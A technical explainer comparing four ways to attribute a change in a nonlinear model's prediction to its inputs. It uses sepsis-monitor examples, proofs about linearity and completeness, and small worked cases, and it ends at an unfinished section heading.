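# Whether differences of attributions, or attributions of differences, explain why a nonlinear model's prediction changed

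## What an attribution is, and four ways to explain a change in prediction

Feature attribution techniques split a machine-learning model's prediction into contributions from each of the model's inputs. Researchers developed most of these techniques to explain a single prediction, such as one about an image or a loan application. But many models predict repeatedly about the same subject as new data arrive, and their users often want to know why the prediction changed.

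Suppose a hospital monitor estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection. The risk climbed from 10% to 90% and has now fallen to 70%, and we want to know which measurements explain the fall. An attribution of the current prediction explains the 70% level instead. Because that level is still high, the attribution may well point to the readings that raised the estimate in the first place. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses this scenario as motivation. The scenario is an illustration, and no attribution method produced the contributions drawn in it. Similar monitors are used in hospitals, however. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied one that alerts nurses in two San Diego emergency departments, and found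 that its introduction was associated with a drop of 1.9 percentage points in in-hospital deaths from sepsis.

The level of predicted risk alone can also hide whether a patient is improving or getting worse. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun et al., 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, compares an improving patient whose risk falls from 70% to 40% with a deteriorating one whose risk rises from 10% to 40%. The monitor shows 40% for both. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar et al., 2019) is motivated by alarm fatigue. Many hospital patients are at high risk for days, and staff start to ignore an alarm that keeps repeating this. An alert might instead fire when the predicted risk of death has risen by at least half and now exceeds 0.2, and its explanation must then account for the rise.

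### Attribution, baseline and completeness

A model is a function f that takes a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number f(x), here the probability of sepsis. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution of f(x) as a list of n numbers, each of which is one input feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline.

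The baseline b is a reference input of the same shape as x. An attribution needs one because holding a cause responsible for an outcome means comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the all-zeros input, the population average and a random training example among the common choices, and argues that every attribution method rests on an assumption of this kind. Two analysts who explain the same prediction against different baselines can get different attributions without either having made a mistake.

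An attribution method is complete when the contributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = f(x) − f(b)

If a sepsis model returns 5% for the baseline and 70% for the patient, a complete method gives each measurement a contribution, which may be negative, and the contributions sum to exactly 65 percentage points. Two complete methods can still differ on the contribution of every measurement.

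### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

The simplest candidate for an attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in one feature. It fails where the model has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level: at an input on the level part the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output it plainly caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

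IGᵢ(f, x; b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In words, the formula averages the slope of the output in feature i along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i between the two. The method is complete for the usual kinds of network and in practice needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Several versions exist for models, and they differ in what it means for a feature to be absent. The version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley gives an absent feature its baseline value. Write v(S) for the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others keep their baseline values. Then

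BShapᵢ(f, x; b) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This method switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time in a random order, and the attribution to feature i is the average change in the output when feature i is switched. This method is also complete. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so exact computation quickly becomes impractical, and software normally samples some orders at random.

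Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with both features at 0 in the baseline and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because the output rises only once both have changed to their input values, whichever changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

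Other methods use an optimiser to learn a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one per input, that marks the readings the prediction depends on. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) classes these methods as unsigned, meaning they show how strongly a reading matters but not whether it pushed the prediction up or down.

### The sliding window

At each time T, a monitor of the kind that Kim and colleagues study takes as input only a window of the patient's record. The window is a W × D grid of numbers, covering the most recent W time steps of D measured quantities. In their experiments on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, the window covers 48 hours and 32 variables, or 1,536 numbers per prediction.

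An hour later, the window has moved forward. It adds 32 new numbers, drops the 32 oldest, and keeps the 47 hours in between. The readings that stay have the same values, but each has moved back one place in the grid, where the model may weight it differently, and each may interact with the new readings. A prediction can therefore change even when nobody has taken a new measurement. In a second illustration by Kim and colleagues, the risk rises from 80% to 85% at a step where the software only copied the last known values forward. The delayed effect of earlier readings caused the increase.

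Because the window slides, there are also two ways to subtract one prediction's attributions from another's. Readings can be matched by position in the grid, newest with newest, or by clock time, so that the 3 p.m. reading in one window is matched with the same reading in the other. Kim and colleagues match by clock time. A reading that has just arrived then has no earlier contribution to subtract, and one that has dropped out has only an earlier contribution, which enters with a minus sign. They consider only pairs of predictions less than W steps apart, because windows further apart share no readings.

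### Four procedures

In this section, x is the earlier input, y is the later one, b is a fixed baseline, and A(f, x; b) is the attribution of f(x) against b. The quantity to explain is f(y) − f(x). When a model distinguishes several classes, Kim and colleagues by default explain the class whose probability rose the most. For the recovering patient, that class is "no sepsis", which rose from 10% to 30% as the probability of sepsis fell by the same amount.

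The difference of attributions is what most people would try first. The analyst explains both predictions against the same baseline and subtracts:

A(f, y; b) − A(f, x; b)

With a complete method, the total is [f(y) − f(b)] − [f(x) − f(b)]. The baseline's output cancels, leaving f(y) − f(x). The procedure also takes little extra computation, because a monitor that explains every prediction already has both lists.

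Someone might equally subtract first and explain afterwards. The attribution on the differenced input is

A(f, y − x; b)

Here the model's input is the changes in a patient's measurements instead of the measurements themselves. A heart rate that went from 90 to 88 enters as −2, a value that never appeared in the training data. A complete method returns contributions that sum to f(y − x) − f(b), which for a general f has no fixed relation to f(y) − f(x).

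Kim and colleagues propose to change the function and leave the data alone. Their wrapper is a prediction-difference function, which takes in both inputs and returns the change:

g(x, y) = f(y) − f(x), with attribution A(g, (x, y); (b, b))

When the windows overlap, g takes the whole record from the start of the earlier window to the end of the later one. A reading shared by both windows therefore enters once, and changing it affects both predictions. If the baseline record has the same values in both windows, as a record of zeros does, then g is zero at the baseline, and a complete method's attributions again sum to f(y) − f(x). Of the 14 existing methods that Kim and colleagues adapt, ten accept g in place of f without modification, and the other four need adjustments. For GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that draws its baselines at random, they run the method twice on f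 with a shared baseline and subtract the results.

The direct attribution of the change makes the earlier input the baseline:

A(f, y; x)

With x as the baseline and y as the input, completeness means that the attributions sum to f(y) − f(x). A feature with the same value in x and y receives exactly zero under both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the change in the feature's value and Baseline Shapley measures the effect of switching the feature from its value in x to its value in y.

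Hardt and colleagues used a forerunner of this procedure. Their baseline keeps every measurement up to the earlier moment and replaces each later one with the last value known by then. For temperatures of 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9°F, taken hourly from noon, the baseline for a change in risk between 1:30 and 3 p.m. is 99, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. Their reason is that at 102°F a slightly different temperature may hardly affect the risk, but a path from 98°F, the temperature at the doctor's last visit, crosses the fever threshold at 100.4°F, where the model may respond sharply. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, extended the idea to groups of inputs, using one sample of data as the baseline for another. An example is a lender whose approvals drift away from what was expected from its training data.

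Some of these variants explain a slightly different quantity from the change between the two predictions. In DeltaSHAP, Kim and colleagues compare the model's output for the current window with its output for the same window without the newest readings. The previous prediction came from a window that also included one older hour, so the sum of the attributions leaves out the effect of dropping that hour. The carried-forward baseline of Hardt and colleagues has a similar gap, because the model's output at 3 p.m. for a patient whose results had not changed since 1:30 may differ from the risk it predicted at 1:30.

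With a complete method, the difference of attributions, the attribution of the prediction-difference function and the direct attribution all add up to f(y) − f(x), so checking the total cannot decide between them. They can still differ feature by feature, because the change in a feature's contribution can differ from what the feature contributed to the change. Suppose the patient's heart rate is the same at both times while her blood pressure recovers, and a fast heart rate raises the predicted risk mainly when blood pressure is low. Heart rate now contributes less to the risk, and the difference of attributions reflects this. The direct attribution gives heart rate zero because it did not change. The attribution of the prediction-difference function is harder to classify, because it explains the change in prediction but measures contributions from a baseline such as all zeros to the actual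 record, rather than from the patient's earlier state to her current one.

### The claim, and two meanings of "linear"

Kim and colleagues hold that, in general, isolated attributions from individual time steps cannot explain a difference between predictions, because they are "irrelevant to such change". They also reject both forms of subtraction. They argue that attributions on differenced inputs fail because the model f is generally nonlinear, and that subtracting one attribution from another fails because "attribution algorithms are also nonlinear". They write that neither procedure "provides valid explanations" and that the results are often implausible, citing a test with the mask method Dynamask. The passage does not define a valid explanation, though much depends on that definition.

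*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compares single-step attribution maps at consecutive time steps for two patients in circulatory failure. The maps do not retain contributions from the preceding steps, which makes it hard to trace afterwards how the warning signs developed. This is a criticism of reading separate maps side by side, and it does not settle whether the difference between the maps explains the change in prediction.

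The two reasons that Kim and colleagues give use one word for two properties. A model is linear in the inputs when its output is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Deep networks are not linear in this sense, which is much of their appeal. An attribution method is linear in the model when the attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For any models f₁ and f₂ and any numbers p and q,

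A(p f₁ + q f₂, x; b) = p A(f₁, x; b) + q A(f₂, x; b)

Sundararajan and colleagues list linearity in the model among the axioms that a good method should satisfy. Integrated Gradients satisfies it however nonlinear the two models are, and so does Baseline Shapley, but a mask found by an optimiser's search is not guaranteed to. So a method can be linear in the model even when the model is nonlinear in its inputs, and the claim that "attribution algorithms are nonlinear" is true only of some algorithms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction is exact in the special case where a method is both complete and linear in the model. Their conference slides count Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, among such methods.

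## When the four procedures must agree: proofs

The special case that Kim and colleagues acknowledge can be proved in a few lines, as can three related results. Two of the four results depend on the shape of the model and two on the attribution method. As before, x is the earlier input, y is the later input, and b is the baseline.

### A model that is linear in its inputs

Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c. The gradient in feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so its average along any path is also wᵢ, and Integrated Gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Switching feature i from its baseline to its actual value changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whichever other features have already switched, so Baseline Shapley gives the same. With a zero baseline, feature i then receives:

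- wᵢyᵢ − wᵢxᵢ from the difference of attributions;
- wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) from the attribution on the differenced input;
- wᵢyᵢ for its later value and −wᵢxᵢ for its earlier value from the prediction-difference function, which add up to wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ);
- wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) from the direct attribution of the change.

All four procedures give the same attributions when the baseline is zero. With any other baseline, attributing the differenced input gives wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ − bᵢ), while the other three still give wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) because bᵢ cancels.

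*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy model of two investments whose combined value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the final capital is $115,000, of which x₁ contributes $105,000 and x₂ contributes $10,000. If x₂ doubles, the final capital grows by $10,000, and all four procedures attribute the entire increase to x₂.

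The proof matches features by their position in the input, and this choice affects the attributions when the input is a sliding window. For example, suppose a linear model reads two values, with weight 1 on the older and 2 on the newer, and three consecutive readings are all 4. The prediction is 12 for both windows. If we match readings by position, nothing has changed, and every contribution to the change is zero. If we match them by clock time, as Kim and colleagues do, the difference of attributions is −4, −4 and +8, from the oldest reading to the newest. The prediction-difference function gives the same three numbers, but the direct attribution gives zeros. Both results are correct, because the nonzero values are contributions of individual readings, while the zeros are contributions of positions in the window.

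On a linear model the choice of attribution method hardly matters either. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, occlusion (set one feature to zero and record the drop in output), the gradient multiplied by the input, and DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer. With a zero baseline, each method attributes wᵢxᵢ to feature i. A method satisfies what they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. Completeness is the case where the set contains every feature. Their Proposition 4 states that all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, and that they then coincide.

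For the "only if" half, Ancona and colleagues argue that a nonlinear model must contain two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. This is true when features interact, but not when the model is only nonlinear in each feature separately. In x₁² + x₂², for example, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect, so occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient times input still fails for this model, because it assigns 2x₁² to x₁, twice the effect of removing it.

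Trained networks can come close to the linear case. Ancona and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether film reviews were positive, one shallow and one an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step. Both reached 87.3% accuracy, so an analyst could not have told from accuracy alone which one was nearly linear. All the methods agreed on the shallow network, which led the researchers to conclude that each word contributed almost independently. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT differed from Integrated Gradients.

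### An additive model with curves

Now let f(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ), where each h may be any smooth curve. The gradient in feature i depends on feature i alone, and adding it up from bᵢ to xᵢ gives hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ). Switching feature i changes the output by the same amount in every order, so Baseline Shapley agrees. Subtracting the earlier attribution from the later one gives

[hᵢ(yᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] − [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] = hᵢ(yᵢ) − hᵢ(xᵢ)

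The direct attribution, which uses x as the baseline instead of b, is also hᵢ(yᵢ) − hᵢ(xᵢ). The two procedures agree for every feature, and the choice of baseline no longer affects the answer.

The attribution on the differenced input is hᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ), which generally differs from hᵢ(yᵢ) − hᵢ(xᵢ). Take a single feature, h(x) = x² and a zero baseline. When the feature moves from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, and both the difference of attributions and the direct attribution give 8. The differenced input is 2, and its attribution is 4. When the feature moves back from 3 to 1, the correct answer is −8, but the differenced input is −2 and its attribution is still +4. Kim and colleagues are therefore right to reject this procedure for nonlinear models, since it can fail when a single feature has a curved effect, even without interactions.

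Whether a model counts as additive can depend on which output the analyst explains. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so all four procedures agree when explaining that output. Its probability is an S-shaped function of the weighted sum of the features, so the effect of one feature depends on the others and the procedures are no longer guaranteed to agree. The classifiers that Kim and colleagues explain return probabilities.

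A network trained on additive data will be only approximately additive. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) simulated 10,000 cases from a sum of five one-feature curves, trained neural networks on them, and compared the two methods at 100 random points. The methods are identical on the true function, but on the trained networks they differed by amounts that Feng and colleagues judged not substantial. The study did not test whether subtracting two predictions' attributions gives the same result as attributing the difference directly, but the small interactions that a network picks up in training would disturb that equality too.

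### A method that is linear in the model

Most networks have strong interactions. For these, the useful result concerns the method. Let z be the whole record covering both windows. Define F₁(z) = f(x), which uses only the earlier window, and F₂(z) = f(y), which uses only the later one. The prediction-difference function is g = F₂ − F₁, so a method that is linear in the model must give

A(g, z; b) = A(F₂, z; b) − A(F₁, z; b)

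F₂ is f with extra readings that it ignores. Integrated Gradients assigns those readings zero, because the gradient with respect to them is zero, and leaves the other attributions unchanged. Baseline Shapley does the same, because switching an ignored reading has no effect at any point in the order. The right-hand side is therefore the difference of attributions for each reading. This holds however nonlinear f is.

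As a check, let f return the smaller of the two readings in its window, and let three consecutive readings be 1, 3 and 2. The output rises from min(1, 3) = 1 to min(3, 2) = 2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes each output entirely to the smaller reading, so subtracting the earlier attributions from the later ones gives −1, 0 and +2. The prediction-difference function is min(r₂, r₃) − min(r₁, r₂). It equals r₃ − r₁ everywhere on the straight line from zeros to (1, 3, 2), so Integrated Gradients again gives −1, 0 and +2.

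Subtraction takes much less computation than the wrapper. For 100 hourly predictions and a 48-hour window, the wrapper needs 3,572 attributions, one for each pair of predictions whose windows overlap, while subtraction reuses the 100 attributions of single predictions.

Kim and colleagues state the identity for any linear method, but the step about ignored inputs is also necessary. For example, a method that divides f(x) − f(b) equally among all inputs is linear in the model and complete. But the wrapper has more inputs than f, so the method divides the change into more and smaller shares, and the two lists differ.

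A less artificial case is the version of the Shapley value that replaces an absent feature by averaging the model's output over the data, given the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi present an example in which this version appears to break linearity. Two features, u and v, both equal 5 at the input of interest. Feature v gets 22.5 from the model v², nothing from the model u, and 13.25 from the model v² + u. But Sundararajan and Najmi explain each of the two simpler models using only the feature it contains. If both features stay on the list, v gets 11.25 from v² and 2 from u, which add up to 13.25. The method is linear for a fixed list of features, but it gives credit to features that the model ignores, so subtraction and the wrapper can disagree when the models are explained with different lists.

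The analyst must also hold the output class fixed. Suppose the risk of sepsis rises from 40% to 60%, and the software explains whichever class is more likely. It explains the 60% probability of "no sepsis" the first time and the 60% probability of "sepsis" the second. If the baseline patient has a 5% risk of sepsis, a complete method's attributions sum to 60 − 95 = −35 points the first time and 60 − 5 = 55 points the second. The difference is 90 points, although the risk rose by only 20. Kim and colleagues avoid this by explaining the same class at both times.

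Subtraction and the wrapper can agree and still both be uninformative. The plain gradient is linear in the model, so the two agree when they use it. In the investment example, the gradient is 1.05 for one investment and 10 for the other at both times. Subtraction therefore gives zero for both investments, as does the wrapper once the earlier and later entries for each investment are added, even though the capital has grown by 10,000. The result also does not cover the direct attribution, which can differ from both when features interact, as in a product of two features.

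### Completeness and a shared baseline

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the total. For a reading r, write A₁(r) for its attribution in the earlier prediction and A₂(r) for its attribution in the later one. For a "linear and complete" method with a fixed baseline, they show that f(y) − f(x) equals the sum of three terms:

- the newest readings, which only the later window contains: Σ A₂(r);
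- the delayed effect of the readings in both windows: Σ [A₂(r) − A₁(r)];
- the removal of the oldest readings, which only the earlier window contains: −Σ A₁(r).

In the intensive-care data, with predictions one hour apart, these terms cover 32, 1,504 and 32 readings. In the example of the smaller reading, Integrated Gradients gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Baseline Shapley splits each output equally between the two readings and gives 1 + ½ − ½ = 1. Both totals are right, but the middle reading's delayed effect is 0 under Integrated Gradients and ½ under Baseline Shapley.

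When the attribution method is complete and both attributions use the same baseline b, f(b) cancels, as shown earlier, and the subtracted attributions sum to f(y) − f(x). Grouping the readings by the windows they belong to then gives the three terms. The theorem lists linearity as a condition, but the proof needs only completeness and a shared baseline.

A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the split is right. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that divides the total equally among all features that have any effect. The rule is complete but not linear in the model. It gives each of the two investments 57,500 dollars before x₂ doubles and 62,500 afterwards. The two differences of 5,000 correctly sum to 10,000, but the rule attributes half of the growth to an investment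 that did not change.

If the baselines differ, even the total is wrong. This can happen with GradientSHAP because it draws its baselines at random. Suppose the risk rises from 70% to 80%, and the baselines drawn for the earlier and later predictions have risks of 5% and 12%. The attributions then sum to 65 and 68 points, so their difference accounts for only 3 points of the 10-point rise. Averaging over many draws shrinks the error but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues report that applying GradientSHAP directly to the wrapper violates completeness for a related reason, because the baseline depends on which window is active, so they subtract two runs with a shared baseline instead.

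### Which methods are linear in the model

Gradients are linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so Integrated Gradients is linear too. For methods that remove features, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives a general argument. It writes each attribution as a weighted sum of the model's outputs for every subset of features left in place. For occlusion, the weight is +1 on the full set, −1 on the set missing only that feature, and 0 elsewhere. For the Shapley value, the weights are the factorial terms in its formula. Since the weights do not depend on the model, these methods are linear.

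LIME samples inputs, records the model's outputs on them, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) writes the fit as a weighted squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients, and whether LIME is linear in the model depends on that penalty. The default is a ridge penalty, on the squares of the coefficients. Ridge regression has a closed-form solution in which a fixed matrix multiplies the model's outputs, so with fixed samples LIME is exactly linear in the model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves linearity in the limit of many samples without a penalty, and finds that the default penalty makes virtually no difference at the default 5,000 samples. Drawing new random samples for each run adds noise to the difference between two explanations.

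A lasso penalty, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the coefficients, sets small ones to exactly zero, so the method is no longer linear. In the simplest case, it moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, say 1, and stops at zero. If two models each have a coefficient of 0.6, both coefficients shrink to 0, but the coefficient of the models' sum, 1.2, shrinks to 0.2.

Garreau and von Luxburg also identify a problem that linearity does not solve. By default, LIME for tabular data sorts each feature into four bins, and its explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. If a patient's measurements all change but stay in the same bins, the two explanations are the same apart from sampling noise. Subtracting one from the other then gives roughly zero for every feature, however much the prediction has changed.

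Linearity rules out several other methods, because it requires that doubling the model's output doubles every attribution and that reversing the output's sign reverses theirs. A learned mask such as Dynamask's has entries between 0 and 1, so it cannot do either in general. FIT, a method for time series, scores readings by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, so it cannot reverse its sign. Attributions reported as absolute values fail for the same reason. If a reading's contribution goes from −10 to +10 points, the change is 20 points, but the difference between the absolute values is zero. Taking the absolute value after the subtraction would give 20.

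Software often scales each map for display so that its largest entry is 1. This scaling fails the doubling test. If heart rate is the largest contributor in both maps, it appears as 1 in both, even if its contribution fell from 40 points to 10.

For DeepLIFT, whether the procedures agree can depend on how the network is wired. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the unit's change in output from the baseline divided by its change in input, and multiplies these ratios back through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such ratios do not obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions. If the wrapper consists of two copies of the network followed by a subtraction, DeepLIFT passes +1 to one copy and −1 to the other, and the result is the difference of attributions. A network that computes the same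 difference with other wiring need not give this result. Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, also depends on the wiring. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for a product of three features, all rising from 0 to 1, it gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies the first two features first, and ½, ¼ and ¼ if it starts with the last two.

DeepLIFT's completeness is also in doubt for some networks. Kim and colleagues list it among their complete methods and use an LSTM in their main experiments. But Ancona and colleagues found that the version they analysed is not complete when a network multiplies signals, as an LSTM's gates do. Their example is max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 4, but their formula with a zero baseline gives each feature 4, for a total of 8. On such a network, even the total in Theorem 1 may be wrong.

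| Method | Linear in the model | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline Shapley | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | Yes | Only without interactions |
| LIME, fixed samples and ridge penalty | Yes | No |
| LIME with lasso selection | No | No |
| DeepLIFT | Depends on the wiring | Not with multiplied signals |
| Learned masks | No | No |
| Divergence scores | No | No |
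| Absolute values, or maps scaled one by one | No | No |

### Is linearity a reasonable demand?

In game theory, a slightly weaker form of linearity in the model is called additivity. It is one of the axioms that single out the Shapley value, together with symmetry and zero credit for players who contribute nothing. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". If that is right, the agreement between subtraction and the wrapper is also a mathematical convenience and does not support either as an explanation.

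Sundararajan and Najmi defend the axiom by arguing that an attribution forces a function into a linear form, so it should preserve any linear structure the function already has. Kumar and colleagues concede that something like the axiom seems necessary for additive models, since without it the equal-shares rule would qualify. Combining two games is also not an artificial operation when explaining a change in prediction, because the change is one output minus another.

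That reply justifies subtracting two attributions, but not the attributions themselves. Kumar and colleagues also show that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, regardless of the features' sizes. If this equal split explains each prediction poorly, subtracting one split from another will not improve the explanation.

Giving up linearity would at least widen the choice of methods. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) cites a theorem that only path methods and their weighted averages satisfy linearity and completeness while also giving zero credit to features the model ignores and the same attributions to models that compute the same function. A path method adds up the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients uses a straight line, and Baseline Shapley averages over routes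 that change one feature at a time. An analyst who wants subtraction to match both the total and the wrapper for every model can therefore choose little besides the baseline and the route.

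## Small worked examples in which subtraction misleads

For Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, subtraction and the wrapper always agree, but the direct attribution can differ from both when features interact. The examples below are small enough to check by hand, and they show how large the difference can be and what else can go wrong. The baseline is all zeros unless stated otherwise, and where no method is named, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same numbers. The first examples are simple products of features, for which Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods agree.

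### A product of two features

Let f(x) = x₁x₂, and let the input move from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Only x₁ changes, and the output rises from 1 to 3. Against a baseline of zeros each feature receives half of the output, because neither has any effect while the other is zero. The attribution is therefore (½, ½) at the earlier input and (1½, 1½) at the later one. The four procedures give:

- (1, 1) for the difference of attributions;
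- (0, 0) for the attribution on the differenced input, which is (2, 0) and has an output of zero;
- −½ and −½ for the earlier values and 1½ and 1½ for the later ones from the prediction-difference function, which add up to (1, 1);
- (2, 0) for the direct attribution of the change.

The attributions on the differenced input don't add up to the rise in the prediction. Subtracting attributions gives the right total but assigns half of the rise to x₂, which did not change. The wrapper does the same, whether x₂ enters it twice or only once, as a reading shared by two windows would. Kim and colleagues' objection that attribution algorithms are nonlinear does not apply here, because Integrated Gradients is linear in the model.

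Whether that credit is a mistake depends on whether the question is about the level of the output or the change in it. The contribution of x₂ to the level did triple, from ½ to 1½, because x₂ now multiplies a larger number. But crediting x₂ with part of the change violates the Dummy axiom in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022), which gives zero to any input whose value is the same before and after. In the paper's example, if someone's wage changes between two years and her education does not, education did not contribute to the change, even if it is one of the causes of her wage. The paper also requires completeness, and for the product the two axioms together leave (2, 0) as the only possible answer.

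Sarpong and Commey explain the same product at the single input (1, 1). They get the attributions (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), and comment that the two "answer different comparison questions".

The extra credit comes from a detour through zero. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, point out that subtracting two zero-baseline attributions treats the change as a move from the earlier input back to zero and then out to the later input. Here x₂ loses ½ as it falls from 1 to 0, then gains 1½ as it rises back to 1. The gain is larger because x₁ rises to 3 after falling from only 1. Neither move describes how the function behaves between the two inputs.

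Sun and Sundararajan also object that the result depends on where a scale has its zero. Suppose the hospital records the amount by which x₂ exceeds 1, much as the Celsius scale records temperature above the freezing point of water. Rewriting the model to match leaves its predictions unchanged. But a baseline of zeros now means x₂ = 1, so subtraction gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). The direct attribution is (2, 0) on either scale.

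A different baseline can repair the subtraction for the same shift. With the baseline (0, 1), the earlier attribution is (1, 0) and the later one is (3, 0), so subtraction gives (2, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a similar choice for a different purpose, explaining why a bank refused a loan. Their baseline matches the applicant on age and other fixed features, so the explanation is more useful because it covers only what she can change. The drawback for a monitor is that the right baseline depends on which features changed between the two predictions. The monitor therefore cannot reuse its stored attributions, and if it has to compute new ones, the direct method requires only one instead of two.

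When the model is a product of two features, subtraction and the direct attribution differ for each feature by the area of the triangle formed by the baseline, the earlier input and the later input. If these are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), the area is 1. Subtraction gives the two features attributions of 1 and 1, while the direct attribution gives them 2 and 0. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, the three points lie on one line, so the area is zero and the procedures agree. With Integrated Gradients, the procedures agree for any smooth model if the baseline lies on the straight line through the two inputs.

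Subtraction does worse with more factors. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. With a zero baseline, each factor always receives a third of the output, so subtraction gives each a third of the increase, about 28.7, whichever factor changed. The direct attribution gives 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. The manufacturing department determines the amount, the procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. If management used the attributions to assign blame or set bonuses, as Sun and Sundararajan suggest, it would treat both departments alike under subtraction.

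### Two changes that cancel

When the inputs to the same product move from (1, 4) to (2, 2), the output is 4 before and after. Each feature receives 2 both times, so subtraction gives (0, 0), as does the wrapper. The direct attribution is (3, −3).

In another example from Sun and Sundararajan, an advertiser's weekly spending is the number of clicks times the cost per click. If clicks double from 100 to 200 while the cost per click falls from $4 to $2, spending stays at $400. The direct attribution is +$300 for the extra clicks and −$300 for the lower cost. The subtracted attributions are both zero, so someone who saw only those would conclude that nothing relevant had happened. They could also both be zero for a patient whose heart rate worsens while her blood pressure recovers.

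The attributions 3 and −3 are averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes first, the output goes from 4 to 8 and back to 4, which gives (4, −4). If x₂ changes first, it goes from 4 to 2 and back to 4, which gives (2, −2). Banks face this dependence on order when they compare two runs of the forecasting systems they use for CCAR, the US Federal Reserve's capital stress test, and for CECL, an accounting standard for expected credit losses. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the conventional "walk", in which an analyst replaces the first run's inputs with the second run's one at a time and records each step. The steps always add up to the gap between the forecasts, but the amount for each input can change materially with the order. The paper proposes averaging over all orders, which is Baseline Shapley with the first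 run as the baseline, and so is the direct attribution.

The attribution on the differenced input, (1, −2), is misleading here. The output for that input is −2 and each feature receives −1, although the model's prediction did not change.

### A model that levels off

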